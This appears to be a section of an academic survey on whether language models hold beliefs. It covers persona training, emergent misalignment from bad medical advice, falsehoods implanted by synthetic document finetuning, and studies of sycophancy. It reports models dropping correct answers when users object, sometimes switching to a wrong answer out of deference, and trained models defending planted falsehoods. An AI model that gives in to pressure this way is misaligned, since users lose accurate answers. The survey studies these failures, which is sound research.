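After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended only 14% of the false claims that its assigned figure would endorse, but 65% of the true ones. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character. The large difference between the two rates suggests that the model's own knowledge determined which claims it kept defending, and that the persona mainly affected how it spoke. The prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so the character might have given way to experts even if the model had not drawn on modern physics. But that modesty should have weakened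 the defence of true claims as well.

The researchers compared these personas with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Their misaligned Llama had learned from bad medical advice, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. The comparison on Llama came out as follows:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
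|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.20, relative to claims the figure would reject | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28, for claims that deny or praise atrocities | 56% | 82% |

The probe results for character training and persona fine-tuning are not directly comparable. When the researchers measured both relative to rejected claims, persona fine-tuning produced a rise of about zero, so character training had the larger effect. Character training also made Llama deny modern facts unknown to the figure 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This is the best evidence in the study that a persona can acquire something like beliefs, although the effect on the probes was much weaker in Qwen.

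The behavioral results on emergent misalignment are weaker evidence of belief than the 56% defence rate suggests. That rate covers 13 kinds of statement, including ordinary errors such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". The model often defended such errors too, even though their probe scores had risen by only 0.01. A general tendency to stand by its statements explains this better than a new belief about oceans. For statements about atrocities, however, the probe score rose by more than a quarter of the distance from false to true, and by even more with the original model's probe. No prompt had assigned the model a persona, so if the shift reflects belief, the belief belongs to the model's default character or to the weights that produce it.

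The amount of training does not explain the contrast. A Llama model trained on the same number of examples in the character of Ada Lovelace defended her false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the matching misaligned model.

The model was also somewhat more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores when challenged. After persona fine-tuning, the defence rate was about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% for those one standard deviation above it. But these scores came from layer 30 of Llama, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure belief.

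### Falsehoods planted in training

An assigned role affects how a model speaks. Researchers can also train a model on new claims about the world and then check whether it treats them as knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a new league, while others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

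The study compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, chosen from 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second changed specific associations stored in the network. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

To test how widely a model applied a false claim, the researchers set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents generally used the false claims in these tasks. Altering individual associations in a model worked poorly.

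The two successful methods gave different results when the claims were challenged. The researchers warned the models that they had learned something false and told them to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false, and sometimes tried to convince the other model. More reasoning did not weaken the trained claims much either. For example, the reasoning of a Qwen model trained on the cake claim mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

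Slocum and colleagues found that a model seldom reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that answers vary with the reasoning text before them. When a model maintains a planted claim throughout one answer, that could therefore be partly because of the earlier text. Maintaining the claim across many separate tasks, with no persona or reminder, is better evidence of a belief held in the weights.

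Standard truth probes did not distinguish prompted claims from trained ones. Under both methods, they usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, except in the most egregious cases. This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a system prompt hardly changed what Llama represented as true. But Slocum and colleagues' prompts were written to persuade the model that a claim was true, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts assigned it the role of someone who believed the claim. If this difference explains the conflicting results, the network distinguishes to some extent between evidence and a role. The studies also scored their probes differently, so confirming this explanation would require giving one model both kinds of prompt for the same claim.

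If a prompted claim registers as true but the model drops it when challenged, the model could have believed it on weak testimony or accepted it as a premise for the conversation. The warning can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains both a request for a sincere answer and evidence that the claim is false. A request for sincerity without that evidence would be a better test.

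Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training on synthetic documents. They relied partly on a feature associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that a model may store some implanted claims partly as suppositions. But the synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

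The models treated the least plausible claims most like accepted premises. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary belief better explains the results for the plausible claims, because the models used and defended these claims and represented them much as they represented real facts.

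### Assigned identities and worldviews

Questions about whether the world is safe, or whether people are good by nature, have no answer key for training a probe. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two surveys on such questions. One measures *primal world beliefs*, very general beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions, with 119 possible positions on subjects such as morality, knowledge and human nature.

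The models answered first without instructions, then again after one sentence telling them they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The AI agent and philosopher roles did not change the primal beliefs, and the two tax roles changed them only slightly. For instance, models told that they help clients evade taxes rated the world as less good and less safe.

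Identity had more effect on the second survey. Philosopher personas moved towards the view that reality is spiritual, and both accountant personas towards the view that nature exists for people. The tax evader changed the most positions. The difference between the surveys does not show that primal beliefs belong to the model and worldviews to the persona. "You are a tax accountant" gives little information about whether the world is enticing, so a model that was only imitating an accountant would have no reason to change that answer. The surveys also differ in format, since the model rates how far it agrees in one and chooses among positions in the other.

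Both sets of answers changed after a long conversation. The researchers let two copies of the same model talk freely for 60 messages, then put the conversation before each survey question. All four primal scores rose towards human levels, and the models became more likely to say that nature is conscious and less likely to explain things mechanistically. The opening instructions alone had a smaller effect. No one had assigned these views as a role, so the result is harder to explain as obedience to a persona. The models could still have been continuing the tone of the conversation, since several dialogues had become spiritual in style.

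Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not examine activations, and they say researchers still need to check whether the model's answers correspond to internal states that guide its behavior elsewhere. At most, the dialogue results support attributing an attitude to the conversation thread, because the weights stayed the same and the effect depended on including the earlier text.

### Whether a persona has its own beliefs

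Sturgeon and colleagues set out to test a distinction from Chalmers's 2025 paper on what users of language models are talking to. They describe it as the difference between a model that merely plays a role and one that has *realized* it. A model that only plays Darwin says "The aether transmits light" as part of a performance, but if it has realized him, there may be a Darwin-like subject who believes this, even though the default Assistant rejects the claim.

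Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief makes the question easier to test, because a quasi-belief can help explain and predict behavior without being a genuine belief. After persona fine-tuning, an observer who attributed quasi-beliefs in outdated theories to the Darwin character would predict his first statement correctly but his reply to a challenge badly. The observer would predict better by attributing to the model quasi-beliefs in modern science and a tendency to speak like Darwin. After character training, the character defended his claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, so attributing the outdated quasi-beliefs to him becomes useful.

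A skilled actor would also defend the character's claims and reason from them, so consistent behavior alone cannot show whether a model is realizing a role or playing it well. The rise in probe scores is some evidence for realization, but its size depends on the probe. On Llama, the rise was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model and 0.04 with the original probe. Sturgeon and colleagues' further checks suggest that the original probe's scale caused much of this difference.

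Character-trained models also kept the persona's prompt during the tests. As with the partisan personas, researchers could end the role-play, in this case by removing the prompt, and then ask the default Assistant about the aether. If the Assistant rejected the aether while the character kept defending it and reasoning from it, the attitude would belong to the character. If the Assistant also accepted the aether, the training would have changed something that several characters share.

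### When a user objects

A model with no assigned role may still drop a correct answer because a user objects. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users made false counter-claims, the models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments.

Small models can do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the answers that two models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters gave to trivia questions. The models changed about 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only about 13% of their initial errors. At those rates, challenges would raise a model's accuracy only if fewer than a quarter of its initial answers were right.

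A model's reversal of its answer after an objection has at least three possible explanations. The model may treat the objection as testimony and revise its belief. It may still represent its first answer as correct but report a different one because training has rewarded agreement. Or it may have no lasting view to revise, and compute a new answer from text that now includes the objection.

It is often reasonable for a model to revise its answer when a user objects. Suppose users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. A model with a credence of 0.95 in its answer has odds of 19 to 1. An objection lowers them to about 6 to 1, or 86%, so the model should keep its answer. A model that starts at 0.6 drops to about 33% and should switch. Reversals should therefore become rarer as the model's initial confidence rises.

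Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found part of this pattern in moral judgments. They replayed conversations with and without a user's objection and measured how often the objection changed the verdict. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's 21 repeated answers were closely divided than when they all agreed. But even when its answers had been unanimous, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often with the opinion than without it. A belief that met Leitgeb's stability requirement should usually survive such a mild challenge, though 21 matching answers do not guarantee a high credence.

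The timing of models' changes in answer also fits the idea that they treat what users say as testimony. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), 84% of the false or disputed answers that models had adopted by the end of a conversation first appeared right after the user's first push. Repeating an objection adds little evidence, so someone who weighs testimony should respond mostly to the first one, but a habit of giving in to the first challenge would produce the same timing.

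Some reversals make no sense as responses to testimony. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly chose Mars when asked which planet is called the Red Planet. The user replied that most people disagreed, and the model cited this supposed consensus and switched to Venus. The objection could explain doubt about Mars but not the choice of Venus, because it gave no reason to prefer Venus to Jupiter or Saturn, which were also options.

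### Changed reports and fresh calculations

If a model has only changed what it reports, the correct answer should still be available. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested this with conversations in which users took a false claim for granted. When either of two models accepted the claim on the first turn, the researchers asked it separately which of two statements was true. The models chose the correct one about 96% and 97% of the time.

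This result shows that the weights still supported the correct answer, which rules out ignorance as the usual reason the models gave in. It does not show that they were concealing what they believed, because the instance that gave in may have represented the false claim as true. A person persuaded by bad testimony would also give the right answer if she forgot the conversation, and starting a new conversation has that effect on a model.

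Evidence from within a conversation is more useful here. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that models often withdrew their concessions. In conversations where the user's mood changed, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had stopped endorsing the user's view by the fourth turn in about 56% of the cases where they had conceded. If mood alone reverses a factual answer, the model is probably adjusting its reports. But some of the tasks concerned personal choices, where a user's despair can be a good reason to change the advice.

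Interventions on activations may eventually help to separate doubt from deference. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced reversals by 4.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 27%. Removing it hardly affected how often the model gave up its answer without adopting another, which suggests that withdrawing an answer and switching to the user's have partly different causes. However, the direction could represent lost confidence as easily as a tendency to agree, and Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction like this in their smaller models.

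Recalculation is easiest to see in arithmetic. Huang and Zhang asked models to follow a program that updates two counters over many rounds, then say whether one of them had passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated under pressure, showing calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six civil objections, compared with 15% when there was no objection. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies ended with the right answer, so the model changed wrong answers under pressure far more often than correct ones.

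By contrast, when a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it wrote that it would recalculate, showed no working and gave a new, wrong value. That looks like deference, though Huang and Zhang stress that they measured only text and cannot say what happened inside either model.

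The amount of room for a reply can change the result even within one model. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. When replies could contain at most 96 tokens, the challenges left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *c* the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is:

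$$(1-a)r - ac$$

A model that starts with 80% accuracy and corrects 43% of its errors when challenged becomes more accurate overall if it abandons fewer than about 11% of its correct answers.

These results are consistent with the view that some answers express no lasting attitude. A model that can reach a different answer just because it has more tokens may have had no settled belief about the question. But people also re-add a column of figures when someone doubts the total, and they can believe the result both times. Recalculation is therefore evidence that the model had no stored belief about that particular answer, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks beliefs in general.

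A model's answer may also persist between turns because of the written text in the conversation. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a transcript containing a complete, correct derivation, objections raised its rate of abandoning the answer by only 4 to 6 points. When the transcript contained only the final value and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. A flawed derivation could protect a wrong answer in the same way. The protection of correct answers did not clearly recur on new problems, but where it occurs, the answer's stability comes from the conversation rather than the model's weights.

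A test within the same conversation could better separate the explanations. Suppose a model reads a report of a serious crack in a bridge, tells a driver that the bridge is unsafe, then agrees with her when she insists that it is fine. Researchers could then ask the model to choose a route for a school bus, without reminding it of the dispute. If it avoids the bridge and its activations still mark "The bridge is safe" as false, it has changed only its report. If it sends the bus across and its activations have shifted too, it has probably come to believe her. If its choice varies between runs with the reasoning it generates, it may have had no settled view for the driver to change.
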